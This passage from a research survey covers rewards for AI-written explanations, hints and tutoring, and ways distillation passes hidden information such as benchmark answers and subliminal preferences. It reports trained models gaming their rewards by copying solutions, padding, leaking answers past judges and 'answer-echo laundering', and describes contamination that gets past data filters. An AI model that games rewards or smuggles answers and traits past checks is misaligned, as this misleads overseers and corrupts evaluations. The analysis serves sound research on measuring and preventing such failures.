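Announcing the letter early therefore lowers the reward. If the teacher waits until its reasoning has made B likely, the divergence and the penalty are both close to zero.

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the term for the highest divergence, which counts only one token. If the explanation already contains a more surprising step, announcing B adds just 0.004 to the penalty, so leaking the answer increases the total reward.

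Cetin and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training another teacher without it (λ = 0). This teacher learned to copy the solution into the explanation. Language models give high probability to text that repeats what came just before it, so a copy raises S without any reasoning. One task was to write a program that computes how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided. The teacher's "reasoning" was the finished write-up, including the code, so the student's training text contained the same write-up twice.

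The table shows how students scored after training on text from different teachers, in percent. All of them started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Teacher without the KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the lowest and highest values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
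| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |

The student did worse after training on the copied solutions than it had before training. It solved only one fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but 52 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, probably because it learned to write a finished answer instead of working the problem out.

The teacher whose reward left out the lowest and highest values exploited it in a different way. Its explanations became repetitive and grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's. Padding that the student fully predicts has almost no divergence, so adding it lowers the average and makes a hard step difficult to detect.

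The full reward seems to track usefulness. Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations for each question and ranked them by reward. They trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those in second place, and so on. The students' scores had a correlation above 0.89 with the ranking. The trained teacher's text also raised the score of a much larger student, Qwen2.5-32B, from 53.2% to 73.2%, so it was useful to more than the 7B model that supplied the reward. However, the two students belong to the same model family, so they may share some quirks.

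Even when the formula works as intended, it may barely penalize a lucky guess, because the KL term penalizes surprise and such a guess need not be very surprising. A teacher that has seen the solution can write "let's try xy = 10", a guess that a student might make too, and every such guess will turn out to be right. A student that learns this habit will guess just as confidently when it hasn't seen the solution. Models that learn from copies of themselves that have seen the solution face the same problem.

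### Penalizing dependence on the hint

Xia and colleagues train a hint writer and a reader together, then test the reader without hints. During training, the reader first attempts each problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, standard reinforcement learning can't learn from the problem, because it works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. The writer then proposes four hints, and the reader makes eight new attempts with each and trains on the attempts made with the best hint.

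The risk is that the reader learns to use hints instead of learning to solve problems. Xia and colleagues measure this risk with *hint reliance*. For a solution τ that the reader wrote with the hint h, it is

reliance(τ) = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q)

A reliance of zero means that the reader was just as likely to write this solution without the hint. A reliance of 1.6 nats means that the hint made it about five times as likely. Let ρ be the average reliance of the correct solutions that the reader writes with the hint, p_h its success rate with the hint, and p its success rate without it. Then

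p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the probability of being correct at all, times the share of that solution among the correct ones. This holds with and without the hint:

P(τ | q, h) = p_h × P(τ | q, h, correct)

P(τ | q) = p × P(τ | q, correct)

Dividing one line by the other, taking logarithms and averaging over the correct solutions written with the hint gives

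ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(correct solutions with the hint ‖ correct solutions without it)

KL divergence is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging this gives the bound.

For example, if the reader succeeds in half of its attempts with a hint and the reliance is 1.6 nats, it must succeed in at least 0.5 × e^(−1.6), or 10%, without the hint. If its rate without the hint is 20%, then 0.92 of the 1.6 nats come from the rise from 20% to 50%. The other 0.68 arise because the hint leads the reader to different correct solutions from those it finds by itself.

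The same equation shows that a very helpful hint cannot have low reliance. A reader that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail eight times in a row. A hint that raises its rate to 50% has a reliance of at least ln 50, or 3.9 nats, whether it contains a brilliant idea or the answer. Only the KL part distinguishes the two. Advice about sums and products leads to algebra that the reader might have written on a lucky attempt without the hint, while saying that the result is the tenth prime number leads to a list of primes, which the reader would hardly ever write from the equations alone.

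The bound also describes the reader before it trains on the hinted solutions, and doesn't predict how much the training will help.

The writer's reward combines reliance with a measure of how much the reader can learn from the new attempts:

reward = [1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] × exp(−max(r, 0) / 0.3)

The part in square brackets is the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures. It is 0.99 when attempts with the hint succeed half the time and 0.66 when they succeed one time in eight. It is zero when every attempt succeeds, so handing over an answer that the reader always copies earns nothing. A hint gets −0.2 if a separate check finds that it contains the answer or a key calculation.

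The other factor is the transfer weight. Here r is the reliance per token, meaning each solution's reliance divided by its length, but the bound applies only to total reliance. Suppose the correct solutions are 500 tokens long and have a total reliance of 50 nats. The reliance per token is then 0.1, which gives a mild transfer weight of 0.72. Putting 0.1 into the bound would suggest that the reader succeeds at least 45% of the time without the hint. Putting in the correct figure, 50, guarantees a success rate of only about one in 10²². Dividing by length keeps long solutions from looking dependent merely because they are long, but the resulting reward is a rule of thumb without the theorem's guarantee.

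It also barely penalizes a hint that simply states the answer. Suppose the hint is "the answer is 29", and the reader writes 300 tokens of ordinary algebra, gets stuck, and puts down 29. Only the last step depends on the hint. If the reader would have written 29 at that point 1% of the time without the hint, the reliance is 4.6 nats, or 0.015 per token, and the weight is 0.95. Harmless wording can be penalized more. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" made the reader begin its solutions with phrases such as "Given the hint". The reader would never write this without a hint, so reliance rose, and they dropped the introduction.

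One of the hints they print appears to have benefited from this weakness. The problem is about a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21, other sides of 10 and 14, and acute angles at both ends of the longest side. The task is to find the shorter diagonal. A line parallel to the side of length 10 cuts off a triangle with sides 14, 10 and 33 − 21 = 12. By the law of cosines, the angle A between the sides of 14 and 12 satisfies

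cos A = (14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 × 14 × 12) = 240/336 = 5/7

The shorter diagonal is opposite the same angle in a triangle with sides 14 and 33, so

diagonal² = 14² + 33² − 2 × 14 × 33 × 5/7 = 196 + 1,089 − 660 = 625

and its length is 25. The other diagonal is about 32.5.

The hint from the writer trained with the transfer weight mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". Xia and colleagues present it as an example of conceptual guidance, but it gives the answer away, with a slight error, and breaks the writer's instruction not to reveal numerical values. With this hint, the reader solved the problem in one of eight attempts. A writer trained without the transfer weight described the parallel line and the law of cosines at length, and the reader succeeded in half of its attempts. That hint calculates the 12 for the reader, but its method works for any trapezoid.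 A single example doesn't show how common such leaks are, and another hint from the writer trained with the weight, for a problem about a moving line segment, is sound advice to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it.

The reader gets no hints in the final test, so its scores do show whether the training helped. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reader | Before training | Trained without hints | With hints, no transfer weight | With hints and transfer weight |
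|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

The transfer weight added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. These are small differences for what seem to be single training runs, especially as Xia and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the benchmarks themselves. In the weight's favour, Qwen improved on all six benchmarks and on two more outside mathematics. Reliance also stayed low during training with the weight but climbed steadily without it, and the writer trained with the weight gave shorter hints with fewer formulas.

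In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, the readers write their own hints. They reached 23.9% and 42.3% on the same benchmarks. Readers that trained with hints from GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, reached only 21.5% and 41.0%, slightly less than with no hints. The paper's conjecture is that the stronger model's hints revealed too much, since the readers that trained with them produced the least varied outputs. This fits the idea that a reader may learn little from a very helpful hint.

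The paper also reports results for an obvious shortcut, in which the reader writes solutions with the hint and is then trained to produce them without it. Average accuracy for a third reader fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Many of those solutions are improbable without the hint, so the reader is learning to imitate text it would not have written.

### Penalizing visible disclosure

The tutor of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues is the one that learned to give away solutions when its reward depended only on the student's success. After each conversation, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the whole conversation still in its input. To discourage telling, they subtract a penalty λ if a judge objects to the conversation:

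reward = share of correct attempts − λ × [1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0]

The judge is a language model with two sets of instructions, one about giving away the solution and one about the tutor's style. It applies each set twice, and the tutor avoids the penalty only if all four verdicts are favourable.

Whether giving away the solution is profitable depends on how often the judges notice. Suppose it raises the student's success rate from 50% to 90%. It is then profitable as long as λ times the chance of detection is below 0.4. To make it unprofitable, the judges have to catch more than 80% of such conversations if λ = 0.5, but only about 27% if λ = 1.5.

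The table shows the results on held-out problems, with a judge from a different developer counting the leaks.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate, in points | Conversations that give away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Even a small penalty removes most of the leaks. As the penalty rises further, the figures fluctuate instead of falling steadily, so differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance in training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the table as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. But much of the 36.2-point rise came from students copying a solution they could see, so the 15-point drop at the highest penalty doesn't necessarily mean that students learned less.

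A judge that looks for disclosure can overlook other faults. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one tutoring conversation as an example of good guidance. It concerns a problem in which someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor wrongly tells the student that the answer is 81, while claiming not to give the answer away, and then praises the student for repeating it.

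The measured rate of disclosure also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) evaluated the same tutor under stricter rules, which a tutor breaks if it names the key method before the student has tried anything or asks a question that performs the key step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" Under these rules, the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, and the model it was trained from did so in 93%. The earlier judge's rate for that starting model was 29.3%.

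*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower rule but enforces it more firmly. A checking model reads each of the teacher's messages and blocks any that reveals the final answer. It allows intermediate results and partial solutions. The student never sees a blocked message, so a leak that the checker notices cannot raise the score. The teacher's reward is the student's success on the same problem with the conversation in its input, minus the student's success without the conversation. Students solved 36% of the problems alone, 48.6% after a conversation with the untrained teacher, and 69.0% after one with the trained teacher.

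Some of that rise comes from learning what the students will accept, because most of them also refuse explanations of the wrong type. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from partial solutions. For the equations x + y = 7 and x³ + y³ = 133, the highest-reward message the rule allows is probably "xy = 10, so calculate 7² − 2 × 10", which leaves the student only arithmetic to do.

### Four hints under three penalties

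The formulas suggest how each kind of penalty would treat different hints for those equations:

| Hint | Improbable text | Dependence per token | Visible disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the sum and the product" | small penalty | small penalty | allowed, except under the strictest rules |
| "xy = 10", with no derivation | large penalty | small if the reader adds its own algebra | Xu and colleagues allow it, stricter rules don't |
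| "The answer is 29" | large penalty | small in a long solution | forbidden |
| "Multiply the first number by four and add one" | large penalty | large penalty | allowed if the judge doesn't do the sum |

A judge and a measure of dependence fail on different hints, so using both makes sense. A judge easily spots a plain 29, but that hint barely changes the measured dependence of a long solution. A judge can miss the instruction to multiply by four, but the measure can catch it because the reader's solution is then a single line of arithmetic that the reader would almost never write without the hint. Xia and colleagues combine the two, although neither caught the hint about the trapezoid.

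The penalty on improbable text suits explanations better than hints, even though it looks best in the table. A good hint often contains an idea the reader would not have had, and the penalty counts this against the hint. One new idea adds little to the average penalty over a thousand-token explanation, but it may make up most of a ten-token hint.

### Hiding the tutor's words

All of these rewards are calculated while the text is still in front of the reader, so they need a penalty to offset the advantage of leaking. Macina and colleagues instead try to remove the advantage. After the conversation, the student gets a new problem that requires the same method. A program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)" and leaves only what the student wrote. The reward is based on

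gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

when the student improves, and on the plain difference when it gets worse. The division gives tutors equal credit for hard and easy problems. If a student solves 28% of its attempts at the new problem beforehand and 46% afterwards, the gain is 0.18/0.72, or 0.25.

The tutor never sees the new problem, so it cannot leak that problem's answer. But some pairs of problems are very similar. In one pair, the student discusses the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53) and then has to find the sum for 34,034 (50). Because these numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, a student whose notes list the factors of the first only has to replace a 5 with a 2.

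Macina and colleagues expected that hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem would not be enough to stop the tutor from telling. They therefore added two rules, enforced by a judge. If the tutor gives away the solution or says something false, the reward is −0.2 whatever the student has learned. They then trained small tutors with one element missing at a time:

| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that give away the solution |
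|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two rules | 0.23 | 61% |
| Reward based on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Reward with the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13% is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't reveal an answer. Each tutor also comes from a single training run. Still, removing the rules doubles the rate of telling while the gains stay nearly identical. Telling no longer increases the reward, but it doesn't reduce it either, so training doesn't discourage it.

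Telling the student the answer still works because the tutor's words can end up in the student's notes. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which moves the answer into the part of the conversation that stays visible. They call this "answer-echo laundering", and their rules now forbid dictation.

An answer passed along in this way is of little use on the new problem, but a full worked solution helps, because the student can follow the same steps with different numbers. By the definition used for hints, this counts as insight. The objection to giving full solutions comes from education research, which finds that people learn more from what they work out than from what they read. The rule against telling is therefore a standard for teaching people, while testing the student on a new problem guards against smuggled answers.

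### When the text should be gone, and when it should stay

If the aim is to teach, the natural measure is what the reader can do afterwards on a new question q′, with no text in front of it:

lasting gain = E[R(q′, y), reader after the text] − E[R(q′, y), reader before the text]

This measure is stronger than the ordinary gain because the reader can't copy a leaked answer from a text that has been taken away. Pruthi and colleagues removed explanations before their test for the same reason. The measure also removes the need to decide how much help a hint may give. A hint such as "xy = 10" counts as good teaching if it makes the reader better at later problems, and otherwise the gain is zero.

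A test must both remove the text and change the question. If only the text is removed, a student that trained on it may have memorized that the answer is 29 and will still give that answer to the old question. If only the question changes, the writer can leak the new answer in a fresh hint. The final tests of Cetin and colleagues and of Xia and colleagues meet both conditions, since their readers answer new benchmark questions unaided. Their rewards do not, because training a new reader for every candidate text would take far too much computing. The KL term and hint reliance take much less computing, but they only predict the result of such a test, and a writer can learn to exploit the difference between the prediction and the result.

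A lasting gain is possible only if something about the reader changes. Cetin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues change the reader's weights, while Macina and colleagues keep the student's notes instead. If the model is fixed and its input is empty, the two terms of the formula are equal, so the lasting gain is zero however good the text was.

The test can also come too early to measure what a teacher has achieved. Under Macina and colleagues' reward, a large tutor stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of such work appear over many problems, but the reward covered only one conversation and one test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that a proper test of learning would come after a delay. All of these students are language models, which don't forget their notes from one day to the next as people do.

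Testing the reader without the text is the wrong test when the text will always be available. A system prompt containing a company's refund rules is supposed to supply information that the reader lacks. Without the prompt, the reader knows no more about refunds than it did before, so the lasting gain would be zero even if the prompt were useful. Airlines likewise let pilots use checklists in flight, so it would make little sense to judge a checklist by how well pilots later fly without it.

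A penalty on dependence is also inappropriate there. Qu and colleagues trained their solver to rely on the text, which is reasonable because the solver has the text when it answers. Xia and colleagues penalize their writer when the reader relies on the text, which is also reasonable because their reader has to answer without it. When the text remains available, the right measure is the gain on new questions with the text present. If a model writes a new text for each question, the two models together should also score higher than the writer does alone.

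## Hidden information in distilled training data

Testing a reader on new questions without the text is fair only if the questions are also new to the writer. A writer that has the test answers can pass them on during training, and the reader still has them in its weights when it takes the test. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, with the writer as the teacher and the reader as the student. The explanation writers in Cetin and colleagues' work were teachers in this sense. A person could check the text their students learned from, but a teacher's outputs can also convey answers that nobody would find by reading them.

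### Labels that contain more than the answer

A model that chooses among several options first gives each one a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A *hard label* names only the winning option, while a *soft label* lists all the probabilities. The probability of option k is

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where z_k is its logit and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that the developer chooses. With logits of 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. A temperature of 10 gives 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%, so the losing options take up much more of the label. At 0.1 the first option gets practically 100%, and the soft label is as good as a hard one.

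Developers use soft labels because students learn faster from them. *Dataset distillation* also relies on soft labels. It uses a teacher to compress a large training set into a few examples from which a student can still learn well. The usual explanation for its success is that soft labels describe patterns in the data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) asked whether soft labels also convey facts that the teacher has merely memorized.

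A small invented example shows how soft labels could pass on a memorized answer that the student never saw. A teacher sorts pairs of numbers (a, b) into "plus" and "minus" by the sign of w₁a + w₂b. It has memorized three arbitrary labels, plus for (1, 0), minus for (0, 1) and minus for (3, 1), by setting its weights w₁ and w₂ to 0.5 and −2. The student sees only the first two pairs. Hard labels would show only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, which leaves the sign of 3w₁ + w₂ open. The soft labels at temperature 1 give "plus" a probability p of 62% for the first pair and 12% for the second. With two options, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) is the teacher's score, so the student recovers w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2. It then computes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the third pair and correctly answers "minus".

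### Recovering answers that follow no pattern

Behrens and Zdeborová ran this experiment at full size. They drew inputs and labels independently at random and trained a teacher until it had memorized every pair. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the items and tested it on the rest. Because the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the student can beat guessing on the remaining items only by getting information from the teacher.

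The simplest teachers were linear, like the one in the example, but with 1,600 weights. Each exact logit gives the student one equation, so about 1,600 items are enough to determine every weight. A linear teacher can memorize almost two random items per weight, which is more than the student needs to see. When the teacher had memorized about 2,000 items and the student saw 80% of them, the student got at least 99% of the rest right. With fewer items, the equations don't determine all the weights, and the student recovered only part of the hidden labels.

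Larger networks leaked information in two ways. In one experiment, networks with a hidden layer of 500 units chose among 100 labels. Some students memorized the soft labels they saw and did better than chance on the rest. With more data, the students' accuracy jumped suddenly to 100%, because they had found weights that reproduced the teacher's behaviour on every input.

The experiment closest to language modeling used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students that trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

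The leak depends on temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. Networks usually learn the rule for this task long after they have memorized their examples, and some teachers were stopped before that point. At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers could correctly answer every sum the teacher had memorized, including sums the students had not seen. On sums that were also new to the teacher, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher made no difference, and a student with enough examples learned the rule and became more accurate than the teacher. Very high temperatures would also stop the leak, because they make all the probabilities nearly equal.

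The small probabilities matter most. In the networks with 100 labels, setting only the smallest entry of every soft label to zero prevented full recovery. In another variant, the researchers removed every example of one label from the student's data but kept that label's probabilities on the other examples, and the student still did well on the missing label. Its accuracy on that label collapsed when they kept the label's examples and removed its probabilities from the others.

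The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and in most of the experiments the teacher and student had the same design. Services that sell access to a model often return only a few of the highest probabilities or none, which should make full recovery much harder. But the results mean that a held-out question has to be new to the teacher as well as the student. The student's test items were absent from its own training data, so a check for overlap would have found nothing, yet they were useless as a test of understanding because the teacher had seen them.

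### Passing on a benchmark through other questions

In the experiments with random labels, the student at least trained on items from the teacher's own collection. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, showed that it doesn't have to. They trained teachers on the test questions and answers of two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of questions from MMLU. The students never saw these questions. They trained on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) or on reading comprehension questions (RACE), with a loss that combined two goals:

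loss = (1 − α) × error on the data set's own answers + α × distance from the teacher's logits

The table shows the accuracy of several students in percent. All the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Student | Training questions | Contaminated teacher | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | either set | no | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| BERT, 2 layers | medical | yes | 73.9 | 62.3 |
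| BERT, 2 layers | reading | yes | 69.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | either set | no | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | medical | yes | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | medical | yes | 39.4 | 47.5 |

A two-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018, cannot answer graduate-level science questions by reasoning, yet it scored close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of 2024. The Llama result is harder to interpret because Mansurov and colleagues give no score for the same model without a contaminated teacher, and a model of that size might answer some of the questions correctly anyway.

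The controls show when the leak occurs. With α = 0, the student learned only from the data set's own answers and scored 25.8% on GPQA. With α = 0.1, it scored 48.5%. Training on just 500 medical questions was enough to reach 49.0%. When each student became the next student's teacher and the students learned only from their teacher's logits, the fifth student still scored 72.2%.

A teacher's knowledge of a test can leak through training questions that make no sense. Mansurov and colleagues replaced the answer options of the medical questions with random characters, and the student scored 56.6% on GPQA. When they replaced the questions with random characters as well, it scored 49.0%. Meaningless content still works because the student is learning how the teacher responds to inputs, and the teacher's memory of the test has shaped those responses. When every question and option consisted of the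 same repeated letter, the score fell to 28.7%. Mansurov and colleagues count this as a remaining leak, but with 198 test questions, random guessing could produce that score.

The version with α = 0 removes the teacher, so it doesn't show whether hard labels from a contaminated teacher would be safe. A student that learned only the teacher's top choice for each medical question would get far less information per question, but enough questions might make up for it.

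### Preferences carried by numbers

A developer who trains a student on text alone, without probabilities, can at least read and filter the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, called *subliminal learning*, that gets past such filters. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They threw away every output that contained anything except numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but didn't get the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it often said "owl".

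According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, slightly changing which numbers it generates. A student built from the same model can reproduce this change by shifting its own activations the same way, which also affects what it says about animals. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so training a different model on the numbers has much less effect.

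Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The *rank* of the correction is the number of independent directions it can take. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a medium rank (8 when the teacher loved cats, 64 when it loved eagles, owls or wolves) and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One set of students trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using the Qwen models' standard system prompt. They mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal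 learning too fragile to be a reliable channel.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first of these findings. When they chose the best learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle vanished, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

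They then produced the effect in other ways. High-rank students that had barely picked up the preference acquired it when a penalty kept their weights close to the original ones. Students that could change all their weights also acquired it, but needed far more number sequences than low-rank students. Feng and colleagues conclude that the cause is regularization, meaning anything that limits training to simple changes, including LoRA. They hypothesize that the simplest way to imitate the numbers is to adopt the preference behind them.

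Other groups have also found exceptions to the claim about LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), training all the weights on 10,000 examples passed on the preference when the optimizer was plain gradient descent, but not when it was AdamW. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 number sequences and found that the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and still by 3.42 at rank 256.

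Both sides agree that filtered numbers can pass a preference from a model to a copy of itself when the copy is fine-tuned with LoRA, one of the most common fine-tuning methods. They also agree that the effect is usually weak or absent when all the weights are trained on only ten or twenty thousand examples. Finding no effect in that setting therefore does not show that the data are safe to use with LoRA or in much larger quantities.

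The finding that transfer depends on a shared base model has held up fairly well. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models. The main exception is a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday instructions instead of continuing numbers. A model judge told the teacher's preference is used to remove even subtle signs of it, but the preference still passes to students from other model families. Later investigators found that the filtered answers still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often identify by reading the data. Transfer between families may therefore come from readable traces that remain after filtering, while transfer through numbers works mainly between copies of the same model.

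A favourite animal is only a few bits of information, and none of these experiments passed on an answer key. But a skill can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count the letters in words answered general instructions, and a copy of the original model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. The skill transferred even though the copy trained on hard labels, meaning the words the teacher had chosen without their probabilities.

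A preference can even pass through text that the teacher didn't write. Another method described by Feng and colleagues starts with an existing collection of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. It measures how much an instruction such as "you love owls" increases the teacher's leaning toward the better answer in each pair, then trains the student only on the pairs with the largest increase. A reviewer could approve every pair, because people or other models wrote them for unrelated purposes and the preference lies in the teacher's selection of pairs.

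### When the teacher has seen the solution

A teacher that is shown the solution doesn't need to have memorized it. In *self-distillation*, teacher and student are copies of one model, and only the teacher gets the solution. The student attempts the problem, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token in that attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* counts more than two hundred works on the method, which is popular because it gives feedback on every token and needs no larger model.

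The difficulty is that the teacher's probabilities depend on something the student can't see. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, express this as an *information gap*:

I(next token; solution | question, text so far) > 0

The mutual information I measures how much the solution reduces uncertainty about the next token, given the question and the text so far. If the teacher skips ahead to "xy = 10", as in the earlier example, the student can match the teacher more closely either by learning the algebra or by memorizing that this question goes with the number 10, a shortcut that fails on new questions. Li, Shi and colleagues report that students typically improve fast and then slowly get worse, and they cite Yang and colleagues, who attribute this to such shortcuts. In Li, Shi and colleagues' own method, the student follows the teacher less closely wherever the two models' predictions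 differ strongly.

The gap in the formula is mathematically zero if each training question comes with one fixed solution, because the question then determines the solution. A student with enough capacity could match the teacher perfectly on the training questions by memorizing their solutions. The gap is a real barrier when the teacher sees something the question doesn't determine, such as the rest of the student's attempt.

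Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, study that case, and prove that a perfect teacher may have nothing to teach. Let H be what the student sees at some point (the question and the text so far) and U what the teacher sees in addition. The best a student can do is to average the teacher's probabilities over everything U might be, given H. With q̄ for this average, the distance between teacher and student splits into two parts:

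average KL(teacher ‖ student) = I(next token; U | H) + average KL(q̄ ‖ student)

Training can reduce only the second part. The first stays the same whatever the student does.

In their example, the task is to write a string of ten zeros and ones, and the string is correct if all ten digits are the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin toss. Two of the 1,024 possible strings are correct, so the student succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt, including the last digit, and writes that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. If the attempt ends in 1, for example, the teacher writes ten ones.

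When the student trains on the teacher's recommendations, it has produced only part of its string at each step. At the fourth digit, for example, it has produced the first three digits but not the last. The last digit is 1 in half of all cases, so the teacher recommends 1 half the time and 0 the other half. On average this is a fair coin toss, which is what the student does already. The same is true in every position, so training changes nothing and the student stays at 0.2%. For strings of length T, the student's success rate is 2^(1−T), so it falls further behind the perfect teacher as the strings get longer.

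A teacher that always writes zeros would also score 100%, and the student could copy it completely after training. Since the two teachers have the same score, we can't predict how much a student will learn from the teacher's score alone. The example is artificial, but experiments show a milder form of the same effect.

*VC-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images and varied what the teacher saw. One teacher saw the answer, another a worked solution, and a third a general description of the image. A fourth saw *visual cues*, a larger model's notes on the details that matter for the question, without the answer. The figures are for students with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 58.0% on mathematics and science questions before training.

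| Teacher also sees | Teacher's score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| the answer | 97.9 | 61.0 |
| a worked solution | 96.6 | 60.3 |
| a description of the image | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| visual cues | 82.3 | 63.4 |

The best teachers did not produce the best students. Wang and colleagues say this is because a student can learn to find the cues in the image for itself, whereas the image doesn't display the answer. The differences are modest, though, and with the two smaller models, visual cues beat the bare answer by only about one point. The teacher also had extra training that the students lacked, so some of their improvement may come from that training rather than from what the teacher saw.

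### Teachers with the wrong solution

The most direct test of whether a student learns from the solution is to give its teacher a different one. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared teachers that saw the full solution, only the final answer, or the problem and solution of an unrelated exercise. They tested five models, limiting student attempts during training to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Before this training, the models averaged 49.6% on competition mathematics.

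| Teacher sees | Attempts up to 256 tokens | Attempts up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Unrelated solution | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Final answer only | 45.9 | 44.6 |

With longer attempts, a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as a solution to the right one. Only combining the full solution with short attempts beat the untrained models, by less than a point. The bare answer hurt performance most, as expected if it encourages shortcuts.

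But another comparison suggests that whether the teacher's answer is correct hardly affects the student's score after training. On problems with whole-number answers, the researchers gave some teachers correct answers and others false ones. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 34.0% before training, reached 39.9% with correct answers and 40.8% or 42.2% with false ones, depending on how the researchers chose the false answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers, and to 56.9% or 58.9% with false ones.

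Some of what the teacher passes on is style. Qwen3 models can answer with a long phase of written reasoning (long mode) or without one (short mode). Li, Xue and colleagues trained students in short mode with teachers in long mode, then tested the students in long mode. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher saw a solution and to 55.4% when it didn't, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode.

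A teacher's style can also harm the student, even when no particular answer leaks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes several studies in which the teacher had the answer and so gave low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student stopped using them. These words often mark the point where a model goes back and tries another approach, which it needs to do when it doesn't have the solution. In one of the studies, models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy. Such a student has learned a kind of shortcut, which is to write as if it had the answer.

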